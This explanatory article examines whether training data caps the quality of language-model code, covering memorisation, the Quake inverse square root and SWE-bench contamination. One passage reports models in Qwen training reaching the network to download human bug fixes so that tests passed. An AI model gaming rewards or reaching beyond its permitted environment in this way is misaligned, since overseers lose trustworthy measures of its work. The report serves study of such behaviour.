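# Training data as a limit on the quality of code written by language models

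## What it means to say that training data limits the code

A large language model is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Source code is text, so a language model can write software. It learns to do so from public code, documentation, textbooks and programmers' answers on forums. Some people conclude from this that a model's code can be no better than the code and techniques in its training data, meaning all the text and code it learned from at any stage. People mean at least three different things by this ceiling claim, and evidence that refutes one version may not affect another.

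A small programming task helps to distinguish the versions. A computer stores a whole number as a row of bits, and programs often need to count the ones. The number 13 is 1101 in binary, so its count is three. The plain method checks each position in turn, which takes 32 steps for a 32-bit word. A well-known trick needs only one round for each 1. Subtracting one from a number turns its lowest 1 into a 0 and every 0 below it into a 1, so a bitwise AND of the result with the original erases the lowest 1 and leaves the other bits unchanged. Repeating this takes 1101 to 1100, then to 1000, then to 0, and the number of rounds, three, is the count. Another method adds neighbouring bits in parallel, first in pairs, then in fours, then in eights, using constants such as 0x55555555 that pick out alternate bits. Many processors also have a single instruction that counts the ones. Reference material,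 which here means public sources that record known techniques, covers all of these methods.

### How a code model is made

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives a fairly full account of how Alibaba built one such model, which anyone can download. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned, to make the correct token a little more likely. The team continued pretraining a general model on trillions more tokens, most of them from human sources. These sources included GitHub code in 370 programming languages (about 600 billion tokens of it in whole repositories), web pages, and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project.

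The team had an older and larger model rewrite web pages as clean text for training, and the score on EvalPlus, a benchmark that runs short programs against unit tests, rose from 54 to 63. The team also created repair tasks by putting bugs into working repositories. It kept a bug only if the project's existing tests failed with the bug and passed once the team removed it, which left about 800,000 tasks. So even before the last stage, some of the training data has no human author.

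Reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning on good example answers. The model attempts a task, and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. For code, the reward can be computed automatically. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal version, a short function that saves the model's program in a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1.0 if they pass and 0.0 if they fail or take more than three seconds. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes large collections of such tasks, each with an automatic check. For the bit-counting function, the tests might check that 0 gives 0, that 13 gives 3, and that a word of all ones gives 32.

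Pretraining rewards a model for matching its sources, while this last stage rewards it for writing code that works, whether or not the code resembles anything a person wrote. How much ability this adds is disputed. It also complicates the claim that the sources set a ceiling on the quality of the model's code, because the model is now learning from its own successful attempts. If those attempts count as sources, the claim is true by definition, so it is informative only if "the sources" means code and techniques that existed before the model produced its own.

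Passing the tests also does not show how the model reached its solution. The Qwen Team had other models write many of the tests and kept those on which independently generated solutions most agreed. An error shared by most of those solutions would therefore remain in the tests. During training on bug-fixing tasks, models tried to reconnect the repository to GitHub and download the human fix. A downloaded fix passes the tests even though the model neither remembered it nor worked it out. The team eventually blocked any command that contained both a repository address and a network tool.

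### Four kinds of quality

Saying that a model's code is "no better" than its training data requires a measure of quality, and there are at least four. Correctness means giving the right answer for every input the requirements allow. Speed covers the time and memory the program uses. Security is how well the code resists an attacker who chooses its inputs or watches it run. Maintainability is how easily another programmer can understand and change the code.

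A function that counts the ones in a binary number can be good in one respect and bad in another. Suppose the plain loop adds up the lowest bit, shifts the number right by one place, and stops when nothing remains. In C, with a signed type, most compilers fill the vacated top position of a negative number with another 1, so the number never reaches zero and the loop never ends. The function will pass a test suite that has only positive inputs, but an attacker who can supply a negative number can freeze the program. The subtraction trick avoids this problem on unsigned words and is usually faster, but its running time depends on how many ones the word contains. That doesn't matter in a chess program, but it leaks information in code that handles a secret key. The parallel method takes the same number of steps for every word, but a colleague who reads its constants without a comment may need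 an hour to see what they do.

The four kinds of quality have not received equal attention in training and testing. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that benchmarks often check whether code functions but not whether it is secure, which may encourage developers to put security second. Benchmarks for maintainability are even less established. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, finds no quality benchmark as widely accepted as SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, is for repair work. Changing the training data can also change one kind of quality and leave another about the same. In *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), researchers removed low-quality functions from a training set and fine-tuned a model on the rest. It wrote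 fewer low-quality functions than a model fine-tuned on the full set, and about as many correct ones.

### Recall and derivation

A model can produce a good bit-counting function in several ways. The simplest is verbatim recall, in which the model writes out training code word for word or nearly so, perhaps with the original author's variable names and comments.

Functional memorisation is harder to spot. For example, a repository's bit counter might ignore the top bit because the project uses that bit as a flag. Someone then asks a model trained on the repository for a function of the same name, without mentioning flags. The model writes a loop with different names and a different structure, but the loop also skips the top bit. If a similar model trained without the repository counts all 32 bits, the behaviour came from the repository's function even though the text did not. Without that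 second model, the comparison proves little, because something in the request might have caused the quirk.

Technique recall is looser still. The model uses the subtraction trick, which appeared many times in its training data, in code that is otherwise new. Most programmers would consider this part of knowing how to program.

Derivation means working the solution out from the requirements, and the sign of it is that the solution changes correctly when the requirements do. If the task changes from counting ones to counting groups of adjacent ones, the answer for 1101 becomes two, but a recited bit counter still gives three. A programmer can reason that each group has exactly one lowest member, a 1 with no 1 immediately to its right, so counting only those 1s gives the right answer. One success of this sort is only suggestive, because some forum answer may cover the variant too. A run of successes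 on variants that probably nobody has written down is much better evidence.

The example also shows why a solution seldom relies on recall or derivation alone. The solution for groups combines a newly derived first step with the old trick as its second. Even the original task takes some judgement, because choosing among the four techniques depends on whether the processor has the instruction, whether the words are mostly zeros, and whether the input is secret.

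Human programmers work in much the same way. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, says that people often download several existing implementations, read them closely, and draw heavily on them without copying them literally. He had a coding agent write an emulator for the Z80, a 1970s processor, from documentation alone and with no internet access. In 20 or 30 minutes it produced about 1,200 lines of C that passed two demanding public test programs. It built up the instructions by class and fixed bugs along the way, which to him looked nothing like "uncompressing" a stored program. He concluded that models normally write new code using known techniques. The way the agent worked is decent evidence that it did not recall the whole program verbatim. It is weaker evidence against functional memorisation, and antirez wanted to see the experiment repeated without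 the documentation but had not found time to do it.

Code can also match a repository without having been copied from it. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts memorised text into passages that the training data repeats many times, passages predictable enough for a model to rebuild, and passages that are neither. Much of the plain bit-counting loop is predictable. Two programmers who have never met will write nearly the same five lines, so a match with some repository is almost no evidence of copying. The parallel method's constants are distinctive, but they appear in a great many places. Only a rare version, with an odd comment or an unusual choice by its programmer, points to a particular source.

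### What counts as memorisation

Lawyers and machine-learning researchers use the word "memorise" more narrowly than programmers do. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines it for a legal audience. A model has memorised a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. This excludes reproducing a few common tokens or writing code that generally resembles many programs. The paper gives the example of a generated picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident. Anyone would recognise the character, but no such picture was in the training data, so by this definition the model did not memorise it. Technique recall falls outside the definition for the same reason, and so does functional memorisation whenever the wording differs enough.

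The definition of memorisation concerns a model's weights, and Cooper and Grimmelmann use separate terms for what the model outputs. They call it regurgitation when a model outputs a near-exact copy of training data, whatever the user wanted, and extraction when the user set out to get one. Memorisation happens during training, and regurgitation is a symptom of it. A company can filter out any output that matches a known repository, but the survey *SoK* (2023) notes that this kind of defence stops the disclosure without changing the weights.

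Researchers can rarely tell what a model has memorised by reading its weights, so they infer it from the model's outputs. The usual test comes from Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contains some *k*-token string *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model, given *p*, produces *s* when it takes the most likely token at every step. For the bit counter, *p* might be a comment and the function's first line, and *s* the body. The test requires access to the training data, which most companies do not release, so outsiders have to attack the model with their own prompts and look for matches on the public internet. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats the results of prompting with real training text as a loose upper bound on total memorisation,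 and the results of outside attacks as a loose lower bound. A long and distinctive match is therefore good evidence that the weights hold the passage, but failure to find one is weak evidence that they do not.

Courts have begun to consider whether a model's weights are legally a copy of works in its training data, and they disagree. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that a German court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, whereas an English court found the opposite about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Lemley and Cooper expect copyright law to settle on a practical test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Cooper and Grimmelmann took the broader view that a model is a copy of any work it has memorised. This legal question does not bear directly on code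 quality, because a model can reproduce excellent code from memory and can write bad code without copying it.

### Three forms of the ceiling claim

In the average form of the claim, a model's code is no better than typical training code. In the best-source form, it can be as good as the best published technique but no better. In the coverage form, it is good only where sources are plentiful. Each form leads to a different prediction about the bit counter.

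| Form | What it predicts for bit counting | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The plain loop, with the usual slips | Code that regularly beats typical training code on a stated measure |
| Best-source | One of the published methods, however long the model works | One checked method that beats every published one |
| Coverage | Good code in C, poor code in a language with few public programs | Equal quality on rare and common tasks of equal difficulty |

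*Large Language Models Are Designed to Be Average*, an essay from the software consultancy Atomic Object, argues that a model that fits its training data will, as a mathematical inevitability, produce ordinary code. Its reasoning is that training minimises prediction error over the whole body of data, and most of that data is ordinary, with dozens of hasty solutions for every elegant one.

The mathematics supports a narrower conclusion. Prediction error is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data *for the context at hand*. Suppose that, after a certain comment, 70 percent of training programs continue with the plain loop and 30 percent with the subtraction trick. The best predictor gives the loop a probability of 0.7 and the trick 0.3, rather than blending them into a mediocre hybrid. Anyone who draws several samples and keeps the fastest will probably get the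 trick. In the inner loop of a chess engine, the proportions may reverse. The argument also covers only pretraining, not the stage that rewards passing tests.

The remaining claim is about defaults. When a request leaves a choice open, the model tends to follow the common habit. The more careful holders of the average form seem to mean this. *They generate more bugs, more security holes*, by Unicorn Developer, reports that Bjarne Stroustrup, who created the C++ language, said on a podcast that model-written code is "imitating old code and getting old performance and old bugs again", though he allowed that this might improve. Low, a database consultant, writes in *Is AI already learning from our old, poor-quality code?* that "the most common answer is not necessarily the best answer". One of his examples is building database queries by joining strings, a widespread habit that lets attackers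 insert their own commands. He also describes how model builders filter their data and give more weight to edited books and well-kept repositories. To the extent that they succeed, typical training code is better than typical public code. Antirez rejects the average form outright. He considers coding agents already superhuman in the range of languages and techniques they can use at once, but he says in the same sentence that they do not produce code humans could not, which is close to the best-source form.

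The best-source form assumes that everything a model knows about programming came from its training data. On this view, the model may select well from that data and combine the pieces competently, but it never produces a new technique by doing so. Chris Lattner, who started the LLVM compiler project, came close to this view after reading through a C compiler written by Anthropic's model Claude. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called it a competent textbook implementation and wrote, "I see nothing novel in this implementation." He did not criticize the borrowing, since he had learned from the older compiler GCC when he built his own, Clang. He also placed the output of current models "near the center" of collective experience. That claim belongs to the average form, although a competent textbook compiler is much better than most public code.

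Lattner's reason is that models do well when they can measure success, and "there is no test suite for an idea that does not exist". This is persuasive for a new way of structuring programs but much less so for an algorithm, because the test can exist before the algorithm does. A machine can time any new bit-counting method and check it against all 4,294,967,296 possible 32-bit inputs. If the best-source form fails, it should fail first on problems like this, and models have since found algorithms that no source contained.

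Every program combines the same few machine operations, so a strict enough defender of the claim could call any algorithm a recombination rather than new, even those that people invented. This form of the claim can be tested only if "better than the best source" means better on a stated measure than anything published. A single verified example of such code would then refute the claim, though no number of textbook compilers could prove it.

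The coverage form rests on the observation that a model learns a pattern more firmly the more examples of it the training data contains. Grady Booch, co-creator of the Unified Modeling Language, said in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering* that current tools have trained mostly on problems "served over and over again", while computing as a whole is far larger. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a related point about whole fields in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, saying that the recent breakthroughs came in code and mathematics, which have masses of specialised training data.

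On popular subjects, this form predicts better code because more sources mean better coverage, while the average form predicts worse code if most of the extra sources are poor. Anyone who holds both forms has to say which effect is stronger. Low saw the second effect outside programming, when ChatGPT answered his hard questions about baseball umpiring correctly but got the easy ones wrong. He suspects this happened because only experts write about the hard ones.

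The best-known example of the coverage form comes from an October 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Coding agents had been little use to him on nanochat, a small project with an unusual structure. Willison (2025) quotes him at length saying that the agents kept misreading his code because they had "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things". On this account, the agents didn't just lack knowledge of his unusual approach, because the many examples they had seen of the usual one also interfered. The transcript in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits* also has him saying that models are "not very good at code that has never been written before". His experience soon changed, and *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him saying of the models that arrived around December 2025, "I can't remember the last time I corrected it". These remarks are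 not measurements, and the last may not concern code as unusual as nanochat. Still, the limit appears to have moved within a few months, which suggests that it has more to do with particular models than with learning from data.

The programmer Simon Willison once shared the worry but no longer does. In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, Willison (2026) reports excellent results with tools he had only just written, which no model could have seen in training. He tells the agent to read a tool's help text first. He also finds that in codebases that use private libraries, the agent studies the existing examples, tries something, and tests its own output. This counts against the coverage form as stated. A defender can reply that the help text is a source too, even though it is supplied after training. But that is a much weaker claim, because it requires one page of documentation at the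 moment of use instead of thousands of examples in training, and a human programmer with an unfamiliar library needs that page as well.

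## The fast inverse square root and Copilot's recited code

The best-known case of verbatim recall by a coding assistant dates from July 2021, a few days after GitHub announced Copilot, a tool that suggested code while a programmer typed. The programmer Armin Ronacher posted an example in which Copilot wrote out a function from the 1999 video game Quake III Arena. The function quickly approximates 1/√x, which the game needed for its lighting. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique to Large Language Model Code* (Hanmongkolchai, 2025) notes that Copilot reproduced the whole function, including the original comments, one of which reads "evil floating point bit level hacking".

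Copilot also attached the wrong licence notice. id Software, the game's developer, had released the source under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Drew DeVault, who founded a competitor of GitHub, described the copying two days later in *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?* (2021). In *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* (2022), he added that the notice named the wrong author and set weaker conditions than the GPL. He also wrote that the prompt was deliberately suggestive and included the function's famous name and the opening characters "float Q_". DeVault was campaigning against Copilot and this detail weakens his case, so he had no motive to invent it.

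In Cooper and Grimmelmann's terms, this was extraction, because the user set out to get the passage. The extraction proves that the model's weights held the function. It doesn't show how often programmers who want something else receive recited code, which GitHub had already studied.

### GitHub's count of recitations

Nearly 300 employees used Copilot in their daily work before its release. Albert Ziegler, a machine-learning engineer at GitHub, searched the 453,780 Python suggestions from that trial for passages that also occurred in the training code. The suggestions covered 396 user-weeks, each a calendar week in which one person used Copilot on Python.

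An automatic filter first selected suggestions in which at least 60 "words" in a row matched the training code. It counted every name, bracket and punctuation mark as a word and ignored spaces and line breaks. An average line has about ten words, so the threshold is roughly six lines. Code the user had already typed counted towards the 60. The filter kept 473 suggestions, and removing near-repeats left 185.

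Ziegler then sorted these by hand. He set aside 144 that were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, or code that almost everyone writes the same way. He called the other 41 recitations. That is one for every 10 user-weeks (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 13 weeks), or about one for every 11,000 suggestions.

All 41 passages appeared in at least ten different training files, and 35 of them in more than a hundred. One was the text of the GPL, which appeared over 700,000 times in the training data and which Copilot suggested as the start of an empty file. Most recitations came near the beginning of a file, where Copilot had little of the user's code to base its prediction on. The Quake function fits both patterns, since programmers had been copying it between projects for two decades and Ronacher's prompt contained little more than the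 function's famous name.

The rate depends on the filter, which missed any copied passage under 60 words and any source that the model had reworded, so the study did not measure functional memorisation or technique recall. The users all worked for GitHub or Microsoft, and GitHub had an interest in a low number, although it published the matched passages so that others could sort them differently. Ziegler also reported that GitHub had since changed Copilot to require some content in a file before it made suggestions, so later users would not have seen some of the 41. Within those limits, the study is good evidence that even this early model seldom copied long passages in ordinary use, but it did not measure the quality of the remaining suggestions.

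### What duplicate filters do now

Ziegler proposed that Copilot should tell users when a suggestion overlapped with its training code. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes a filter, introduced that June, that instead blocks suggestions of 150 characters or more if they match public code, ignoring whitespace. GitHub later added code referencing, which lets a matching suggestion through and shows the repositories that contain the match and any licences it detects.

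According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on GitHub. Typically, fewer than one percent of suggestions match. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. When suggestions appear as the user types, Copilot checks only those the user accepts unchanged. Copilot's autonomous agent, which works on a task in the background, cannot block matches. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that even if a company has chosen blocking, the agent keeps the matching code and highlights it in the session log, so someone has to read the log to find it.

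A match in this index is weaker evidence of recitation than a match in Ziegler's study, because the index is a list of public code and not a record of what the model trained on. GitHub advises users to test the feature by letting Copilot complete fizz buzz, a beginners' exercise in printing numbers and replacing some of them with words. The sample log lists a GPL-licensed file as a match, but this is no more a sign of copying than a match for the plain bit-counting loop would be. The filter can also miss copied code. A new program could borrow the one line that makes the Quake function remarkable without triggering the filter, because that line has only 26 characters.

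### How the trick works

That line is `i = 0x5f3759df - (i >> 1);`. The constant follows from the way computers store fractions, so one can derive it instead of having to remember it.

A computer writes a positive number *x* as (1 + *m*) × 2ᵉ, where *e* is a whole number and *m* lies between 0 and 1. The common 32-bit format, or float, uses one bit for the sign, eight bits for the exponent and 23 bits for the fraction *m*. It stores the exponent as *E* = *e* + 127, where 127 is called the bias, so that the stored value is not negative. The number 4 is 1.0 × 2², so its exponent field holds 129 and its fraction field holds 0.

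Suppose a program now reads the same 32 bits as a whole number, *I*. The exponent field sits to the left of the 23 fraction bits, so it counts 2²³ times as much:

*I* = 2²³ × (*E* + *m*) = 2²³ × (*e* + *m* + 127)

The base-2 logarithm of *x* is *e* + log₂(1 + *m*). Between 0 and 1, the curve log₂(1 + *m*) starts and ends on the straight line *m* and never rises more than 0.09 above it, so *m* plus a small correction σ is a fair substitute. That gives

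*I* ≈ 2²³ × (log₂ *x* + 127 − σ)

The whole number is therefore a stretched and shifted logarithm. *Generalising the Fast Reciprocal Square Root Algorithm* (Day, 2023) quotes the graphics researcher Jim Blinn, who wrote in 1997 that the bit pattern "gives a piecewise linear approximation to the logarithm function".

Logarithms turn powers into multiplication. If *y* = 1/√*x*, then log₂ *y* = −½ log₂ *x*. Writing both logarithms in terms of their bit patterns and rearranging gives

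*I*(*y*) ≈ ³⁄₂ × 2²³ × (127 − σ) − ½ *I*(*x*)

The first term does not depend on *x*. With σ = 0.0450466, it is 1,597,463,007, or 0x5f3759df in hexadecimal. Shifting the bits of *I*(*x*) one place to the right halves it, so one shift and one subtraction produce the bit pattern of a first guess without a division or a square root.

The function then improves the guess by Newton's method, which follows the tangent of a curve down to zero. Lomont, in *Fast Inverse Square Root*, a 2003 note that circulated widely, applies it to the curve 1/*y*² − *x*, which is zero exactly when *y* = 1/√*x*. The step simplifies to

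new *y* = ½ × *y* × (3 − *x* × *y*²)

For *x* = 4 the true answer is 0.5. The bit pattern of 4, read as a whole number, is 129 × 2²³ = 1,082,130,432, and half of it is 541,065,216. Subtracting that from the constant leaves 1,056,397,791. As a float, this has an exponent field of 125, which means 2⁻², and a fraction of 0.9324, so the first guess is 1.9324 ÷ 4, or about 0.4831. One Newton step gives ½ × 0.4831 × (3 − 4 × 0.4831²), or about 0.4992. Lomont tried every positive float and found that the error after one step never exceeded 0.18 percent. On his machine the function ran about four times as fast as the ordinary calculation.

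Day credits this code to Greg Walsh and Cleve Moler, who were reusing a bit-manipulation technique they had learned from an unpublished 1986 paper by William Kahan and K. C. Ng. How they arrived at that particular σ remains unclear.

### A test with altered constants

Nothing in the derivation depends on the square root. For any power *p*, the same steps lead to

*I*(*y*) ≈ (1 − *p*) × 2²³ × (127 − σ) + *p* × *I*(*x*)

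For another number format, the constant has to be recalculated with that format's number of fraction bits in place of 23 and its bias in place of 127. Asking a model for a version in which the famous constant is wrong could therefore show whether it derives the constant or recalls it. Such a test is a perturbation, a controlled change to a problem that shows whether the model still performs well. Later experiments apply the same idea to whole benchmarks.

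The inverse cube root, 1/∛*x*, is a good first request because three parts of the function must change. The constant becomes 0x54a2fa8d, the shift becomes a division by three, and the Newton step becomes ⅓ × *y* × (4 − *x* × *y*³). For *x* = 8 the true answer is again 0.5, and each incomplete adaptation gives a different wrong number.

| What the model changes | Result for *x* = 8 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, apart from the function's name | 0.3535, the inverse square root |
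| The division, with the old constant | A first guess of about 1.15 million |
| The division and the constant, with the old Newton step | 0.2712 |
| All three parts | 0.4991 |

The first three rows all suggest recall, though of different amounts of the function. A slightly wrong constant in an otherwise correct program suggests an arithmetic slip and is weak evidence for or against recall.

The test should score a program by its error over many inputs, not by its constant, because several constants work about equally well. Lomont compared three. The one that theory favoured gave the best first guess but the worst result after a Newton step, though the maximum errors after that step were all between 0.175 and 0.178 percent. Zhu (2026), in *Automated Derivation of Approximate Arithmetic Constants via Differential Evolution*, found another constant for the square root by automatic search. For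 the inverse cube root, the search gave 0x54a21dbe, a little below the constant from the rule. A limit of 1 percent after one Newton step would accept all of these constants and reject every faulty version in the table.

Double precision, with 52 fraction bits and a bias of 1,023, is another clean variant. The rule gives 0x5fe6eb3be0000000, whereas the remembered constant produces an enormous negative number. Half precision, with ten fraction bits and a bias of 15, is unsuitable because a model could recite the wrong constant and pass. The best constant is 0x59ba, which Zhu confirmed by trying the candidates one by one, but a program that stores the old constant in 16 bits keeps only its last four digits, 59df, which happens to be close enough to work.

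A correct answer is weaker evidence that a model worked out the constant if someone has already published the variant. Lomont printed a constant for double precision in 2003, Day cites inverse cube roots published in 2012 and 2021, and Zhu's manuscript gives a constant for half precision. A model could have learned any of these as it learned the original. An invented format avoids this problem. With 16 fraction bits, seven exponent bits and a bias of 63, the rule gives 0x5e6eb4, which has probably never been published. The old constant, cut to its low 24 bits, gives less than a trillionth for *x* = 4, where the right answer is 0.5.

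Even then, a model that passes may have reasoned from the bit layout, or it may have recalled a general rule, since Day and Zhu have both published such rules, and put in the new numbers. The second is recall of a technique followed by a small derivation, which is how most engineers would do it with a reference book open. In neither case has the model recalled the finished function verbatim. The tester also has to decide whether the model may run code, since a program can search for a good constant in under a second. A model that finds the constant this way is still working from the requirements, but it hasn't shown that it understands why the constant works.

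Nobody appears to have published such a trial on recent models. Most current models would probably pass, at least on the cube root, since they handle much harder algebra. In the nearest real experiment, Hanmongkolchai adapted Ronacher's test for conversational models but still asked for the original function. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote instructions for the function as comments only, which mentioned "a magic number" without giving its value. StarCoder2-Instruct, an open model with 16 billion weights, followed the comments and supplied 0x5F3759DF from memory. Comma, a model with seven billion weights trained only on openly licensed text and code, produced meaningless bit operations.

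Comma is a poor reference model for StarCoder2, so that contrast is weak evidence that the training data made the difference. Comma is less than half the size, has had no training in following instructions, and failed even at the plain inverse square root, for which it returned half of *x*. StarCoder2's two answers are more informative. Asked directly, it wrote a function that matches the tidied version in Lomont's note line for line, apart from the function's name and the spacing, so its source was probably one of the many copies of that version rather than the game. When it worked from the comments, it used the same constant in differently structured code, which is closer to technique recall.

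### Why the famous version can be poor advice

A model that recites the Quake function perfectly may still be suggesting the wrong code for a current computer. Intel introduced a processor instruction for approximate inverse square roots in 1999, the year the game came out. On an Intel processor in 2009, the instruction took 0.85 nanoseconds per number, compared with 3.54 for the Quake function, and was more accurate. Most programs today should use the ordinary library function or the instruction.

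The original code also reads a float's bits by treating the float's address as the address of a whole number, which, as Zhu notes, the C and C++ standards leave undefined. A compiler may assume that the two kinds of address never refer to the same memory, and may reorder or drop operations on that basis. The game also declared the whole number as a `long`, which has 64 bits on many modern systems, so on those systems the program reads four bytes that do not belong to the float. StarCoder2's version written from comments used a safe alternative, a union, which is a C construct that permits the reinterpretation. A forum thread for the Julia language, *The mathematical mystery inside the legendary ’90s shooter Quake 3*, mentions another, a C++20 function that copies the bits properly.

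The famous constants are not the most accurate ones for the trick. Day reports that in 2010 Jan Kadlec retuned the constant together with the two numbers in the Newton step, which cut the worst error from 0.175 to 0.065 percent without extra computation. Most copies still use the old numbers. A model that follows the most common version will fall short of the best published one, as the average form of the ceiling claim predicts. Asking a model for the most accurate version that needs no extra computation would test whether it can do better.

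The altered versions may be more useful in practice than the original. Day points out that processors generally have no instruction for other fractional powers, such as those used to correct image brightness, and that the general library function for powers is slow. Chip designers have a related need, because their circuits have built-in constants for approximate arithmetic and, according to Zhu, every new number format for AI hardware requires new ones.

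## Bug fixes recalled from a public benchmark: SWE-bench Verified

Programmers recognised the Quake function when Copilot reproduced it because the function is famous, but few people would recognise a typical bug fix, which may be two lines long and known only to the project's maintainers. This makes recall hard to rule out in SWE-bench, a test of bug fixing whose scores became a standard part of new model announcements.

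### How the benchmark works

Each task starts from a GitHub issue, a bug report or request that the project's maintainers have since resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. It does not see the gold patch, the fix the maintainers accepted, or the tests used to judge its change. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The others already pass and have to keep passing, to check that the change broke nothing else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

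The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. According to *SWE-bench* (2023), the paper that introduced the test, the median issue has 140 words and the median project has just under 1,900 files. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task. It kept 500 that seemed to have clear descriptions and fair tests, and named this subset SWE-bench Verified. More than 80 percent of its fixes change only one file (*RepoMirage*, 2026), so finding that file is a large part of the work.

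The issues, fixes and tests are public on GitHub, and companies train their models on data from GitHub. This makes it hard to avoid contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in the training data of the model being tested.

### What three models reproduced

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that February. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

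OpenAI looked for memorised content by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to get details of the task from one of the other models. It could change its approach after each answer, for example by writing the first words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new detail each answer contained. Because GPT-5 had the solution and might have given it away, a second judge model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the cases OpenAI published.

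All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. OpenAI published one example from each model but no overall count, and the examples vary widely in what they prove.

Gemini's example is the most convincing. The prompt contained only the ID of a task from Django, a framework for building websites, and a request for the task's full text and patch. Gemini described the bug, a username check that accepts a name ending in a line break. It also gave the right file and line numbers and the fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in two search patterns. Many Python programmers would write the same fix once they knew about the bug, but nobody could work out the bug from a task ID.

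GPT-5.2 received part of an issue's title, which said that Django's login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the two lines that the maintainers had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the lines are in the wrong place. The real fix puts them after a step that looks for the username under another name, such as an email field. GPT-5.2 put them before that step, so a program that passes an email address in that field could no longer log anyone in. The model labeled its patch approximate. Its recall was good enough to count as contamination, even though its code was worse than the source.

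Claude's example comes from Astropy, an astronomy library. Claude quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it word for word, but the gold patch deletes those lines. They were in Astropy's public source before the fix, and an agent working on the task can open the file and read them. The quotation clearly shows that Claude recalled Astropy's code, but not that it remembered the fix, most of which the prompt had already described.

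*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models recall details of these tasks. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, starting with the task's ID and a broad hint, and withheld the repository. Every model tested supplied specific details that were not in the prompt on more than 65 percent of the tasks, and recovered concrete content from the patch or the tests on more than 18 percent. The lower figure is better evidence of recall, because the higher one includes naming an affected file or function, which someone who knows Django could often guess.

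### How a flawed test rewards memory

OpenAI also found faults in the benchmark's tests and task descriptions. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks, or 59.4 percent. That rate applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 tasks make up 16 percent of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Even so, 16 percent is well above the 5 to 10 percent error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

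In 49 of the tasks, the tests were so narrow that they accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task was to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The maintainers' solution happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A working solution that calls the function something else fails before the tests check anything. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide. For example, the maintainers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in one pull request, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

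A model that remembers the missing detail has an advantage on such tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which lets a web form change existing records without creating new ones. The issue did not explicitly ask for this parameter. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django's release notes describe it under version 4.1, so the model could have learned about it there, as a programmer could, without memorising the fix or seeing the benchmark.

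Narrow and wide tests together affect 75 tasks, or 15 percent of the benchmark. If only one of two models that are equally good at fixing bugs remembered the details, their scores could differ by up to 15 points, more than twice the six-point gain that prompted the audit. The real difference is probably smaller, because a model can sometimes guess a name from the project's conventions.

Models have since scored above 83.6 percent, the highest score possible if all 82 tasks that the audit found faulty were unsolvable. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on a model from April 2026, gives that model's score as 93.9 percent, so the model must have passed at least 50 of the 82. It may have remembered the missing details or guessed them well, or the reviewers may have been too strict in calling tasks faulty.

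*Benchmark Contamination*, a page of the same summary, reports that Anthropic checked for memorisation by having Claude compare each patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the model had memorised it. Copied code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, while overlap that any competent programmer would produce did not. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks from every model's score, and the new model's gains remained however strict the cut-off. This is good evidence that the gains don't come from verbatim recall, but the check would probably miss a case like `edit_only`, because a patch that is new except for one remembered name looks like ordinary work.

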